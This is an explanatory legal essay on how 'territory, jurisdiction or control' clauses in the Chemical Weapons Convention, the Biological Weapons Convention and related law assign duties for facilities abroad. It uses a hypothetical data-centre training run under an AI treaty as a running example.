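# "Jurisdiction or control" clauses in arms control treaties and facilities on foreign soil

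## What do "territory", "jurisdiction" and "control" mean in a treaty?

In arms control treaties, states agree to give up or limit certain weapons, or to open the work behind them to inspection. A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, called its parties, so its drafters have to settle which places, people and acts each party answers for. The usual formula covers a party's territory and places or activities "under its jurisdiction or control". Versions of it appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the comprehensive safeguards agreements under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies all peaceful nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons. When a country's citizens run a factory at home, territory, jurisdiction and control all belong to the same state, but when they run one abroad, the three can belong to different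 states. This problem would arise often under an agreement on artificial intelligence, because companies build and rent out computing power across borders.

Suppose that a company from State A (the home state) runs a data centre in State B (the host state), and that a developer from State D rents computing power there to train an AI model. The company is the operator, and the developer is the tenant, which decides what runs on the machines. Now suppose that a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, and the developer starts one. The building, the power supply and the local police are in B, the company's head office and directors are in A, and the people who chose to start the run are in D. Which of the three states has to stop the run, and which has broken the treaty if nobody does?

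The meanings of "territory", "jurisdiction" and "control" depend on the treaty's wording, which is based on older law about what a state may do beyond its borders and what it is responsible for there.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over persons, places or acts. Lawyers distinguish between rule-making jurisdiction, which a state uses when its parliament forbids something, and enforcement jurisdiction, which it uses when its officials arrest a suspect, search a building or seize a machine. The classic authority is *The Case of the S.S. "Lotus"* (1927), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

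The French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight people on board died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision. France told the Permanent Court of International Justice that Turkey had broken international law and asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds on Demons's behalf. Turkey asked only for a judgment that its courts had jurisdiction. The judges split six to six (*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*), and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

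Lawyers still cite a passage from *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* that treats enforcement and rule-making differently. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another ..." unless a rule from custom or a treaty permits it. When making rules, however, a state may exercise jurisdiction on its own soil over acts that took place abroad without first finding a rule that allows it. Turkey had done this, as the collision happened outside Turkish waters but the arrest and trial took place in Turkey.

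The generous half is now much more doubted than the strict half. Most international lawyers hold that a state needs some recognised link, such as the offender's nationality, before it may apply its laws to conduct abroad, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has since reversed the result for ship collisions. Nationality is among the oldest accepted links, so A could still make it a crime for its citizens to run a forbidden training job at the data centre in B, and could try them when they came home. It is less clear whether a company has a nationality in the same sense.

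An inspector who enters a server hall, demands the logs and puts a seal on a rack is exercising power in the place where the hall is located. A's officials therefore cannot do this in B unless B agrees, for the occasion or in advance by treaty. International inspectors also need the host state's consent, which it usually gives by joining the treaty that created the inspectorate. If B has not joined, A has no right to admit inspectors to its company's sites in B, even if it has promised to do so.

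A still has a good deal of leverage at home. It can fine the company, order its directors to hand over records kept at the head office, or order them to cut off a customer. B might object to that last order because its effects would fall on B's soil, but A's officials would not have to leave A to enforce it. A home state can therefore act alone to carry out a treaty duty to *prohibit* conduct abroad, but not a duty to *inspect* abroad.

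### What territory adds

The fullest official explanation of the three words is in a document outside arms control, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Its articles cover lawful activities, such as operating chemical plants and dams, that may do serious physical harm across a border. They place the duty to prevent that harm on the "State of origin", the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity is planned or carried out.

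The International Law Commission added "territory" to "jurisdiction or control", already the more common formula in environmental texts, to stress the territorial link wherever one exists. In a draft of June 2001, it also cited states' uncertainty about how far the law lets them exercise jurisdiction beyond their borders, but it left this reason out of the final version. In the final commentary, territory is "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction", and where two states have competing claims to govern an activity, the claim based on territory prevails. The Commission allowed for cases in which international law limits the territorial state's authority, giving the example of a foreign ship in innocent passage through coastal waters, for which the flag state is responsible. A commercial data centre has no such status, so on this reading B is the state of origin in the A–B–D case.

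That does not fully settle whether A and D have obligations. The Commission also wrote that where several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that territory prevails. The Commission may have been thinking of the sea, since the June draft gave coastal waters and exclusive economic zones as the usual places where jurisdictions mix. The statement could also be read more broadly, to mean that the territorial state is always responsible and any other state with authority over the activity must use that authority as well. The word "planned" raises a separate question about D, because the developer plans its training run there. The word more naturally refers to projects that have not yet begun, since the articles are about prevention, but the text does not exclude applying it to the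 place where the planning happens.

According to the Commission, a host state owes due diligence over the work of private firms on its soil, meaning a real effort to regulate and supervise, without a guarantee of success. It gave two examples that fit the data centre rather well. After a fire at the Sandoz chemical works polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The older example is the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, while Britain was neutral. Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in domestic matters. The arbitrators thought this too narrow because a neutral state whose laws are insufficient has a duty to amend them. The dispute is a close precedent for the A–B–D case, since it also involved a private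 builder, a foreign customer and a host government pleading the limits of its own law. By the same reasoning, B could not excuse itself by saying it has no statute on AI training.

The 2001 articles carry limited authority. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, reports that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, which is much weaker than adopting them as a treaty. The Commission's index page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), listed no treaty based on them. The articles also exclude activities that international law prohibits and harm that does not flow from an activity's physical consequences. For example, the Commission explains that they cover the risk of a weapons stockpile exploding by accident, but do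 not treat the weapons' later use in war as a consequence of the stockpiling. The articles are therefore a guide to what the words mean, but a treaty that bans or caps an activity may give the same words a different scope.

### Control without legal title

"Control" covers a state that has power over a place but no right to it. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion. South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. The Security Council asked the court about the legal consequences, and the court answered by 13 votes to 2 that the South African presence was illegal and that South Africa had to withdraw its administration immediately.

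If South Africa had no legal authority in Namibia, it might claim to have no legal duties there either, and a state would then improve its position by breaking the law. The court ruled this out by holding that a state answers to other states for what it does in a territory because it has "physical control" there, whether or not its legal title is valid. The International Law Commission quoted this passage thirty years later and generalised the point. In its account, control attaches legal consequences to a state that exercises jurisdiction in fact but lacks it in law, as in unlawful intervention, occupation and annexation.

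Control in this sense belongs to a *state*. If A's army occupied the district of B where the data centre stands, A would control the site and be responsible for it. If A's company only holds the lease and the keys, the company controls the building, not the state. People who loosely call data centres abroad "American-controlled" or "Chinese-controlled" tend to confuse state control with company control.

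### Holding the site and directing the work

Some texts apply the formula to a *place* under a state's control, and others to an *activity* under its control. Showing control of a place requires evidence of who holds the site, such as whose police can enter, whose soldiers guard the gate and who can expel the occupants. Showing control of an activity requires evidence of who directs the work, such as who gives the orders, sets the specification and can stop it.

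The distinction between controlling a place and controlling an activity rarely matters at a chemical plant, because the people who direct the work are usually on the site. It matters more in a rented data centre. B controls the site in the relevant sense, but no one in B needs to know what the machines are doing. The developer's engineers direct the training run from D and may never visit B. If D's defence ministry gave those engineers their orders, the activity would arguably be under D's control, while the place would remain under B's. A treaty that mentions only places would not cover D's role.

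In an early debate at the International Law Commission, one member proposed that the articles should cover activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, "or in territory under its effective control". This would have tied control to land. The final text ties it to the activity, but the commentary explains control using the example of Namibia, which was a dispute about land. A paragraph in the June 2001 draft, which the Commission later dropped, dealt with short-term effective control by one state over activities legally under another's jurisdiction. It would have placed the duty on the controlling state once the other state showed that it had been effectively ousted. The final commentary still lists unlawful intervention, but it does not discuss in detail a state that directs an activity abroad without taking over the place.

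Two recent opinions on climate change leave the meaning of "jurisdiction or control" unclear. In ITLOS (2024), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "activities under their jurisdiction or control" covers private as well as public actors, provided that a link of jurisdiction or control ties the activity to the state. It called the concept broad, extending beyond territory to areas where a state may lawfully exercise authority, such as its exclusive economic zone, and to ships and aircraft on its register. These are all examples of jurisdiction, and none shows what "control" would add. The International Court of Justice, in its climate opinion of July 2025, required states to regulate "public and private operators within the States' jurisdiction or control", but did not define the phrase in its discussion of that duty. It applied the phrase to *operators* there, and to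 *activities* or *areas* elsewhere in the same discussion. A lawyer could argue from "operators" that a home state must regulate its companies wherever they work. These passages do not settle the point, because neither court was discussing a company's plant in another country.

### Four tests for who answers

Drafters who want to avoid these uncertainties can specify more exactly what links a state to a facility. Four kinds of link cover most possibilities, and each applies to a different state, or to none, in the A–B–D case.

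| Test | The duty falls on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place test | the state that governs or holds the site | B, because the data centre stands on its soil |
| Ownership test | the state that itself owns or possesses the item, wherever it is | A, if A's government owns the chips |
| Nationality test | the state whose citizens or companies carry out the activity, wherever they do so | A for the operator, D for the developer |
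| State-link test | the state that funds, authorises or controls the activity, or has it carried out on its behalf | D, if its defence ministry pays for the training run |

The ownership test covers only what a government itself owns or possesses, so no state is responsible under it if a private company bought the chips. The place test has the advantage that the responsible state is also the one whose police can enter the building, but no state is responsible under it if B has not joined the treaty. In that case, a nationality test would still apply to A and D, provided that they are parties and that the treaty counts companies as nationals.

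## Why does the chemical weapons treaty reach citizens abroad but not companies?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) treats companies as persons at home but omits them from its rule on conduct abroad. Its parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. Since private firms can make nerve agent too, Article VII(1) requires each party to pass the ban on to them and to individuals. The paragraph has three clauses, and the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, quotes them in full:

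- The territory clause, (a), requires a party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" from doing anything that the Convention forbids to states, anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction, and to enact penal law against it. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are bodies such as companies.
- The control clause, (b), requires a party not to permit any such activity in a place under its control.
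- The nationals clause, (c), requires a party to extend its penal law to any such activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

Only the territory clause mentions companies. It and the control clause apply based on where an activity takes place, while the nationals clause applies based on nationality and covers only human beings. In *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for a workshop in Rome, Gestri (1991) analysed a draft with almost the same wording. He took the territory clause to include a party's ships, aircraft and coastal waters. The control clause, in his reading, seems to cover land that a state holds in practice, such as occupied territory or a military base abroad. A company's plant on such land would fall under the control clause, which covers any activity there, whoever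 carries it out.

A chemical company from a state that is party to the treaty might build a plant in a state that is not, and make mustard gas there. If the plant manager is a citizen of the home state, that state must have a law under which it can try her when she returns. But the treaty does not require the home state to forbid what the company does there, even though the company hired her, paid for the plant and keeps the profits. If the host state were also a party, it would have to prohibit the work for everyone on its soil, including the company. The omission therefore matters most where the host state has not joined the treaty or does not enforce it.

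### What the negotiators recorded

The negotiators considered companies but left them out of the treaty's provision on conduct abroad. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991), from the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, contains the August 1991 draft of the treaty. An appendix includes a two-page chairman's summary of consultations held in 1990 on "Jurisdiction and control".

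Delegations had last discussed the subject in 1987, so they began by exchanging general concerns. One was how parties should exercise jurisdiction over their nationals abroad, and the chairman added "including legal entities" in brackets. Delegations generally agreed that the duties should be comprehensive and clear, but should not demand what a state could not deliver. They also accepted a duty to regulate people and companies on a party's own territory. They disagreed on whether a party should "prohibit and prevent" private violations or promise something less, such as "to prohibit" or "not to permit", and on whether to mention control at all. They also disagreed on how far states were "able and/or willing" to enact penal law for their nationals abroad, including companies.

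The August 1991 draft shows the compromise. Article VII no longer contains the word "prevent", control has its own clause, and the duty to punish conduct abroad covers people but not companies.

The chairman's summary names no countries and gives no reasons. Some states were probably unable to go further, or thought they were. German and Italian law, for example, did not then recognise corporate crime, so a duty to enact penal law for companies abroad would have conflicted with a basic principle at home. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the territory clause in the final treaty requires penal law against forbidden activity by both people and companies at home. The OPCW took the view in 1998 that "penal" could include administrative sanctions. On that reading, a state that did not recognise corporate crime could have fined its companies for conduct abroad, as it did for conduct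 at home. Unwillingness seems the better explanation, and the trade disputes of the previous decade give a good reason for it.

The sources differ slightly on when the rule on nationals abroad was drafted. According to the Conference on Disarmament, the 1990 consultations produced the new text, but Gestri found no such rule in the 1990 draft and dated it to the 1991 version. Perhaps the delegations agreed too late in 1990 for that year's draft. In the 1991 draft, penal law appeared only in the nationals clause. For the final treaty, the negotiators moved the duty to enact penal law into the territory clause, which also covers companies, and left the nationals clause to extend that law abroad. They could easily have extended it abroad for everyone covered by the territory clause, but they kept the words "natural persons".

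A footnote in the same draft shows that delegations were also thinking about work in non-parties. The Convention lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, and the footnote records a debate over whether to extend one of the prohibitions on Schedule 1 chemicals to Schedules 2 and 3. One view was that this would pose "particular legal problems" because of the nationals clause. The worry was presumably that each new ban would add to the crimes a party must prosecute when its citizens commit them abroad. Another view was that the question needed more thought if parties could still make or use those chemicals on the territory of non-parties.

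### A branch is part of the company, a subsidiary is not

Gestri called the omission a "lacuna" and thought companies would use it. Press and other reports had described firms in developing countries, particularly India, that were controlled by western nationals and had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

Disputes over extraterritorial law usually begin when one state claims a power over conduct abroad and others object. According to Koplow's *Long Arms and Chemical Arms* (1990), the Chemical Weapons Convention would make exercising that power a duty. Governments that had spent years protesting against such claims would then have to make similar ones themselves, which would make their later protests look weaker.

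Gestri thought nationality was the only link on which the negotiators could agree. He rejected universal jurisdiction, under which any state may punish certain crimes, such as piracy, regardless of who commits them or where. He considered it unrealistic because customary law, which binds states without a treaty, did not then forbid developing or producing chemical weapons. Relying on nationality left open the question of when a company counts as a national.

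The answer depends on how the company has set up its foreign business. A branch has no separate legal existence, so a company that operates through a branch runs the foreign plant itself, and the branch shares the company's nationality. Gestri took the rule on company nationality from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), which rejected Belgium's claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company formed in Canada. The court held that the state entitled to protect a company is traditionally the one under whose laws it was formed and in whose territory it has its registered office. Gestri proposed that the Convention should require each party to forbid all companies formed under its laws from taking part in banned activities anywhere, and he expected no special objections.

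His view had earlier support. In *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation*, Dahlitz describes an argument over sanctions against Southern Rhodesia, in which Switzerland defended its handling of companies registered there by saying that a state may apply its law only on its own territory. The UN's Legal Counsel replied in 1973 that a state may legislate for its nationals and legal persons abroad, provided it enforces the penalties at home. This is the *Lotus* case's distinction between making and enforcing rules, applied to companies.

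A subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under the host state's law. Under the reasoning in *Barcelona Traction*, this makes it a national of the host state, even if the parent owns every share. At first sight, then, the home state's jurisdiction over its nationals does not cover the subsidiary. A firm could therefore avoid a rule about companies formed in the home state by cheaply registering a new company abroad.

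*Barcelona Traction* is an uncertain basis for deciding which state may regulate a company, because the court was deciding which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. The court's two criteria, the place of formation and the registered office, can also point to different states once national laws are applied. Dahlitz notes that most states look to the place of formation, while many European states look to the company's principal office. A company formed in a state that looks to the principal office, but managed from a state that looks to the place of formation, might have no nationality under either law. States can avoid the problem by defining company nationality in the treaty, as they already do in tax and commercial agreements.

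### The pipeline dispute

The United States had for decades claimed authority over foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. Gestri traces this claim through US embargoes on China, North Korea and Cuba, and US sanctions on Rhodesia, Uganda and Iran. In one case, the US government ordered an American company, Fruehauf, to stop its French subsidiary from fulfilling a contract to supply truck trailers to China. Three French directors went to court in France, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary and perform the contract. The United States then dropped all charges.

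The *Fruehauf* case shows that a home state can fail to control a foreign subsidiary even when it regulates only the parent company. The United States gave its order to the American parent, which it was entitled to regulate, and the parent passed it on. The French court then removed the subsidiary from the parent's control. A host state that objects strongly enough can usually do this, because the subsidiary exists under its law and the staff and property are on its soil.

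The largest dispute came in 1982, after Poland's government imposed martial law. The United States wanted to keep American firms out of a Soviet pipeline that would carry gas from Siberia to western Europe. Its first regulations applied only to companies formed in the United States. On 22 June, it extended them to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to foreign firms re-exporting oil and gas equipment with American parts, and to equipment made abroad with American technology.

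European governments protested. Britain and France passed laws forbidding their companies, including subsidiaries of American companies, to comply. Several companies delivered the equipment anyway, and the United States cut off their access to American exports. In a note of 12 August, which Gestri quotes, the European Community called the measures "unacceptable under international law because of their extra-territorial aspects". The Community relied on *Barcelona Traction*, conceding that the case was about diplomatic protection but arguing that it reflected a general principle.

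A Dutch court agreed in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* (17 September 1982). It ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the equipment it had contracted to supply for the pipeline. The court found that Sensor had Dutch nationality because it was formed under Dutch law and had both its registered office and its real centre of administration in the Netherlands. Since every test gave the same result, the judgment is little help in deciding the nationality of a company formed in one state and managed from another.

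Given this history, Gestri found it hard to imagine the same governments accepting a treaty rule on subsidiaries. In 1984, a British minister was still calling the American claims "the most persistent source of tension" between the two countries. Even the United States had become more cautious. At a congressional hearing in June 1989, the State Department official Reginald Bartholomew seemed to rule out applying American sanctions law extraterritorially to firms that helped other states acquire chemical weapons.

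The pipeline dispute is weaker evidence than it first appears that states would object to a weapons treaty covering foreign subsidiaries. The European governments wanted the pipeline, and part of their complaint was that Washington was making their companies follow US trade policy towards the Soviet Union. A host state that had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention could hardly claim that a ban on making nerve agent interfered with its policies. It might still object to another state regulating companies on its territory, but that regulation would help it meet its own treaty duty. States outside the convention could object to both the policy and the method, and a rule on subsidiaries would matter most in those states.

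### When states look past the separate company

A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it ignores the separation between a company and its owners. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice observed that national courts sometimes do this to prevent fraud or "the evasion of legal requirements or obligations", and that the idea could play a similar role in international law. Gestri asked whether states should have to do the same when a firm uses a subsidiary to escape the Chemical Weapons Convention. He left the question open but collected examples of states that had disregarded that separation.

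Gestri's examples vary in how much they help a home state. The European Community applied its competition law to parent companies outside the Community by treating them and their European subsidiaries as one economic unit. In wartime, states have treated companies on their own soil as enemy property because the owners were enemy nationals. In both cases the host state started with a company on its own territory and looked to the foreign owner. A home state trying to regulate a plant abroad has to start with the owner and reach a company in another country. Only Gestri's last examples do this. A Swedish law of 1979 banned investment in South Africa and covered the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark passed similar legislation. These laws are precedents, but there are only two of them, and they regulated investment rather than what went on inside a foreign plant.

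Dahlitz went further, using another passage in *Barcelona Traction*. The court distinguished the duties a state owes to another state from those it owes "towards the international community as a whole", such as the duties not to commit aggression or genocide. She suggested that duties to control weapons of mass destruction might belong to the second group. If so, a home state should use every domestic means to carry them out, even against the wishes of a non-party host, as long as it does not violate the host's territory or political independence. But the court's examples did not include arms control, and Dahlitz offered this as a proposal for developing the law. She also recognized that someone would have to decide when a state was truly acting for everyone, since states that want to import technology may see export restrictions as a way to protect the exporters' industries.

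The sanctions against Iraq are a better guide than the pipeline to what governments would accept when they share an aim. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council required every state to stop trading with Iraq. Within days, governments had to decide which companies their orders would cover, and Dahlitz quotes several of the resulting rules. The British order covered bodies formed under United Kingdom law. The American order covered companies organised under United States law, "including foreign branches". French regulations on financial dealings with Iraq exempted the foreign branches and subsidiaries of French institutions.

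None of these three definitions covered foreign subsidiaries. Britain and the United States did cover their own companies, and the American order expressly included branches. In August 1990 the two governments were already doing what Gestri would recommend for the Chemical Weapons Convention a year later, while delegates in Geneva were settling on a weaker rule. France's exemption for branches suggests that some states would have resisted even Gestri's recommendation.

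### How much the omission lets through

The territory clause still applies to what a company does at home, which covers more than Gestri allowed for. The Convention forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it bans, and the territory clause extends that prohibition to companies on home soil. A head office that sends plans or chemicals to a weapons plant abroad therefore commits an offence at home, even if the plant belongs to a separate company or the host state has never joined the treaty.

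| Conduct linked to a weapons plant in a non-party | Does the Convention require the home state to prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| A citizen of the home state works on weapons at the plant | Yes, under the nationals clause |
| A foreign citizen does the same work | No |
| The company knowingly supplies the plant from its head office | Yes, under the territory clause |
| The company runs the plant itself, through a branch | No, but the home state may choose to |
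| A subsidiary runs the plant | No, and host states have often denied that the home state may do so |

Cases are difficult when the head office did nothing incriminating, or when nobody can prove that it did. Dahlitz called one version of this "treaty laundering". A company gets a licence to export goods with no military use and sends them to its subsidiary in another state party that enforces the treaty poorly. The subsidiary adds the parts that make the goods useful for weapons and ships everything to a state outside the treaty. The parent may or may not know. Dahlitz cites a 1991 press report about a precise milling machine that a foreign subsidiary had made suitable for weapons work by adding a laser alignment system. Each state can say that what happened on its own territory was harmless, or that the harmful part happened elsewhere.

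The negotiators could also deal with non-parties by cutting off their supplies. In August 1991 the United States circulated a paper proposing that parties trade in scheduled chemicals only with one another, and a footnote to the draft in the Conference on Disarmament report mentions it. The 1996 model law that the OPCW quotes forbids transfers of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to or from anyone in a non-party, except as the treaty's annex allows. Customs officers can enforce a trade ban at the border without a rule for deciding a company's nationality, but the ban is useless against a subsidiary that buys its materials locally.

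A state can also prosecute the people who run the company. In 1992, a court in Darmstadt was trying directors and employees of two German firms over supplies to Iraq. Dahlitz reports that UN inspectors had gathered enough material in Iraq after the war to make a prima facie case against German companies, but the UN refused to let its officials present it in court. A rule covering companies abroad would not have solved the problem of getting this material into court, but it would allow a court to fine the company, which may matter more to shareholders than a manager's conviction. It would also help where the responsible managers are foreign citizens, who fall outside the nationals clause while they work abroad.

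### What states did afterwards

In the treaty's first years, many parties did not carry out even the duty to cover individuals. By November 1998, more than 18 months after the treaty entered into force, only 40 of 119 parties had told the OPCW what laws and administrative measures they had adopted. Of the texts its staff had reviewed, 26 seemed complete enough to be effective, and only 18, from about 15% of the parties, extended penal law to nationals abroad. Some laws were still being translated, and other parties may have had laws they had not reported. One reason for the gaps was that some legal systems apply criminal law to citizens abroad only for a short list of crimes, so parliament had to add chemical weapons offences to the list.

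A party may go further than the Convention requires. The model law of 1996 provides that "no person" may do the forbidden acts, and extends this to acts abroad by "a national" of the party, without limiting the extension to natural persons. A country that copied the model and regards companies formed under its law as nationals could arguably prosecute them for conduct abroad.

Under the United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the main offences apply abroad both to British nationals and to bodies formed under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. This rule, which Gestri had wanted in the treaty, covers a British company's foreign branch but not its foreign subsidiary. The American statute covers conduct abroad by "a national of the United States", a term from immigration law that refers to individuals. For companies abroad, the United States thus kept its chemical weapons law to the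 treaty's minimum, although it had pushed hardest to regulate foreign subsidiaries in its trade embargoes.

Sweden instead gave its courts power over crimes against the Convention committed abroad by anyone, whatever their nationality. The OPCW pointed out that this made the offence a crime of universal jurisdiction for Sweden, an approach Gestri had thought unrealistic seven years earlier. In 1998, the Harvard–Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, was drafting a treaty to make such jurisdiction general among countries. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* describes the aim as individual criminal liability, so the draft would have covered a foreign plant manager more clearly than the company that employed her.

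The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) later adopted the same limit to natural persons. Article III requires each party to prohibit people and companies from carrying out nuclear explosions on its territory and in places under its jurisdiction or control. Anywhere else, a party must prohibit only "natural persons possessing its nationality" from doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no nationals clause, but its parties have since urged one another at review conferences to cover companies as well.

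## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require for laboratories abroad?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans member governments from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons to deliver them. This ban has no territorial limit, so a government that made such weapons in its own laboratory abroad would violate it. Only Article IV deals with private conduct. It requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

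*National Implementation Measures*, a University of Bradford briefing paper by Pearson and Sims (1998), described the scope of Article IV as the broadest possible. The article is also vague, because it does not mention citizens, companies or funding and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not refer to a "place" under a party's control. If a company from one state runs a laboratory in another, the host state clearly has to prohibit weapons work there, because the laboratory is on its territory. The duty of the company's home state depends on what Article IV requires to be under that state's jurisdiction or control.

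### What has to be under a state's control?

Article IV lists activities, such as development and production, then items, such as agents and toxins, and ends with a phrase about territory, jurisdiction and control. This phrase could describe either the activities or the items. Many later texts offer a third possibility, that it describes the place. For example, scientists in a host state's public health institute might carry out a project that another state's defence ministry designed and can stop at any time. The ministry directs the work, but it does not possess the building and may not own the germs. Article IV would apply to the ministry's state only if "control" describes the activity.

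The best argument that "jurisdiction or control" in Article IV describes the items comes from Article II, on destroying existing stocks. The *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (August 1971), reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, requires a party to destroy or convert all agents and weapons "which are in its possession or under its jurisdiction or control". There the phrase clearly describes the agents and weapons, and the drafters might have meant the same in Article IV. But in Article IV they left out "which are" and "possession" and added "within the territory", which fits production at least as well as it fits a toxin.

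The negotiators' summary supports the reading that Article IV's three links (territory, jurisdiction and control) apply to the activities. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), which negotiated the treaty in Geneva, reported to the UN General Assembly that Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to stop the "activities prohibited in article I" wherever any of these links exists. Its report did not discuss work that one state directs in another state's building, and as preparatory work it ranks below the treaty's text. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows interpreters to use such material when a text is ambiguous, as this one is.

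The parties have sometimes written as if "control" referred to control of land. At a review conference in 1986, they noted the importance of measures to guarantee compliance within "the territory under the jurisdiction or control of a State Party". This wording merges three separate links (territory, jurisdiction and control) into one and omits "anywhere". Pearson and Sims report that the next conference, in 1991, returned to the full formula, restoring "anywhere" at Ukraine's request.

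The reading of Article IV based on activities therefore has the most support. Under this reading, "control" depends largely on the state's link to the work, although the treaty does not specify how much a state must direct the work to have control.

"Jurisdiction" could be read very broadly. A state may make laws for its citizens abroad, so their work in a foreign laboratory is arguably "under its jurisdiction". Article IV would then require the home state to legislate for them, and for a company's foreign branch, even without a separate clause on nationals. One objection is that Article IV also requires the state to "prevent" the work, and its police cannot lawfully enter a foreign laboratory to stop it. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that Article IV requires "any necessary measures", which need not include unlawful ones, and that the threat of prosecution at home is a way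 to prevent a crime.

### The clause on companies that disappeared in 1971

Britain started the negotiations in July 1969 with a draft that covered only biological weapons. According to UK Parliament's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the Foreign Office minister Mulley tabled the draft and announced the same day that it would ban the use, production and possession of biological agents. In September, the Soviet Union and eight allies responded with a draft, attached to the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1969), that also covered chemical weapons.

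Article 4 of the Soviet-bloc draft made each party "internationally responsible" for compliance by people and companies active on its territory, "and also by its legal and physical persons outside its territory". Responsibility could therefore rest on either territory or nationality, and it expressly extended to a party's companies abroad. Two decades later, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention refused to cover companies abroad.

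By March 1971, the Soviet bloc had agreed to deal with biological weapons first. Its new text, the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), shortened the clause to make each party responsible for compliance "by legal or physical persons of that State". This removed the reference to territory, so a host state would no longer clearly be responsible under the clause for a foreign company's laboratory on its soil. A separate article required parties to pass laws against the banned activities but did not specify where those laws had to apply.

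On 5 August 1971, the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical drafts, which no longer contained the clause on people and companies and gave Article IV essentially its present wording. Nobody seems to have recorded the reason for the change. The committee's report names the delegations behind several changes to other articles but gives no author or reason for this one. The new formula may have come from the British draft. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Five Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1971), Japan's delegate, Tanaka, paid tribute to Britain because the identical texts had been developed from its draft, but he was describing the texts as a whole.

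The drafting history shows that the negotiators had a nationality test in front of them and chose words that do not clearly contain one. This does not show that they decided against a rule for companies abroad, because they changed the kind of duty at the same time. If a state is "internationally responsible" for a company's compliance, it may be in breach whenever the company is, even if it has good laws and enforces them. Article IV requires a state only to take the necessary measures. Western governments, with large private industries, had an obvious reason to prefer the Article IV duty, whether the company was working at home or abroad. The negotiators may also have thought that "under its jurisdiction" already covered nationals.

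### What the review conferences added

The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years and try to agree by consensus on a declaration covering each article of the treaty. In September 1991, the third conference repeated the formula from Article IV but added a comma before "anywhere", which allows the word to apply to jurisdiction as well as control. On a proposal from the United States, the conference also invited each party to consider applying its measures to "actions taken anywhere by natural persons possessing its nationality".

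The invitation was only "to consider" the step, "if constitutionally possible and in conformity with international law", and it did not cover companies. Pearson and Sims note that its wording closely matched the nationals clause then being drafted for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A UN research paper that Goldblat and Bernauer wrote for the conference had recommended laws addressed to both "natural and legal persons", which would have included companies.

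The invitation is evidence against the view that Article IV already required laws for nationals abroad, because states do not normally invite one another to consider doing what a treaty obliges them to do. The phrase "if constitutionally possible" makes it unlikely that the conference was encouraging parties to carry out a duty that many had neglected. Most governments in 1991 apparently saw jurisdiction over nationals abroad as optional.

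Some parties had already extended their laws to acts by their citizens abroad. Australia was the first. According to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, its Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 covered acts by Australian citizens outside the country. A German law of November 1990 applied to acts committed abroad by German citizens. The American statute of 1989 established jurisdiction over offences committed "by or against a national of the United States", so it also covered foreigners who attacked Americans abroad. The United States was therefore asking other parties to accept a basis for jurisdiction that it already used.

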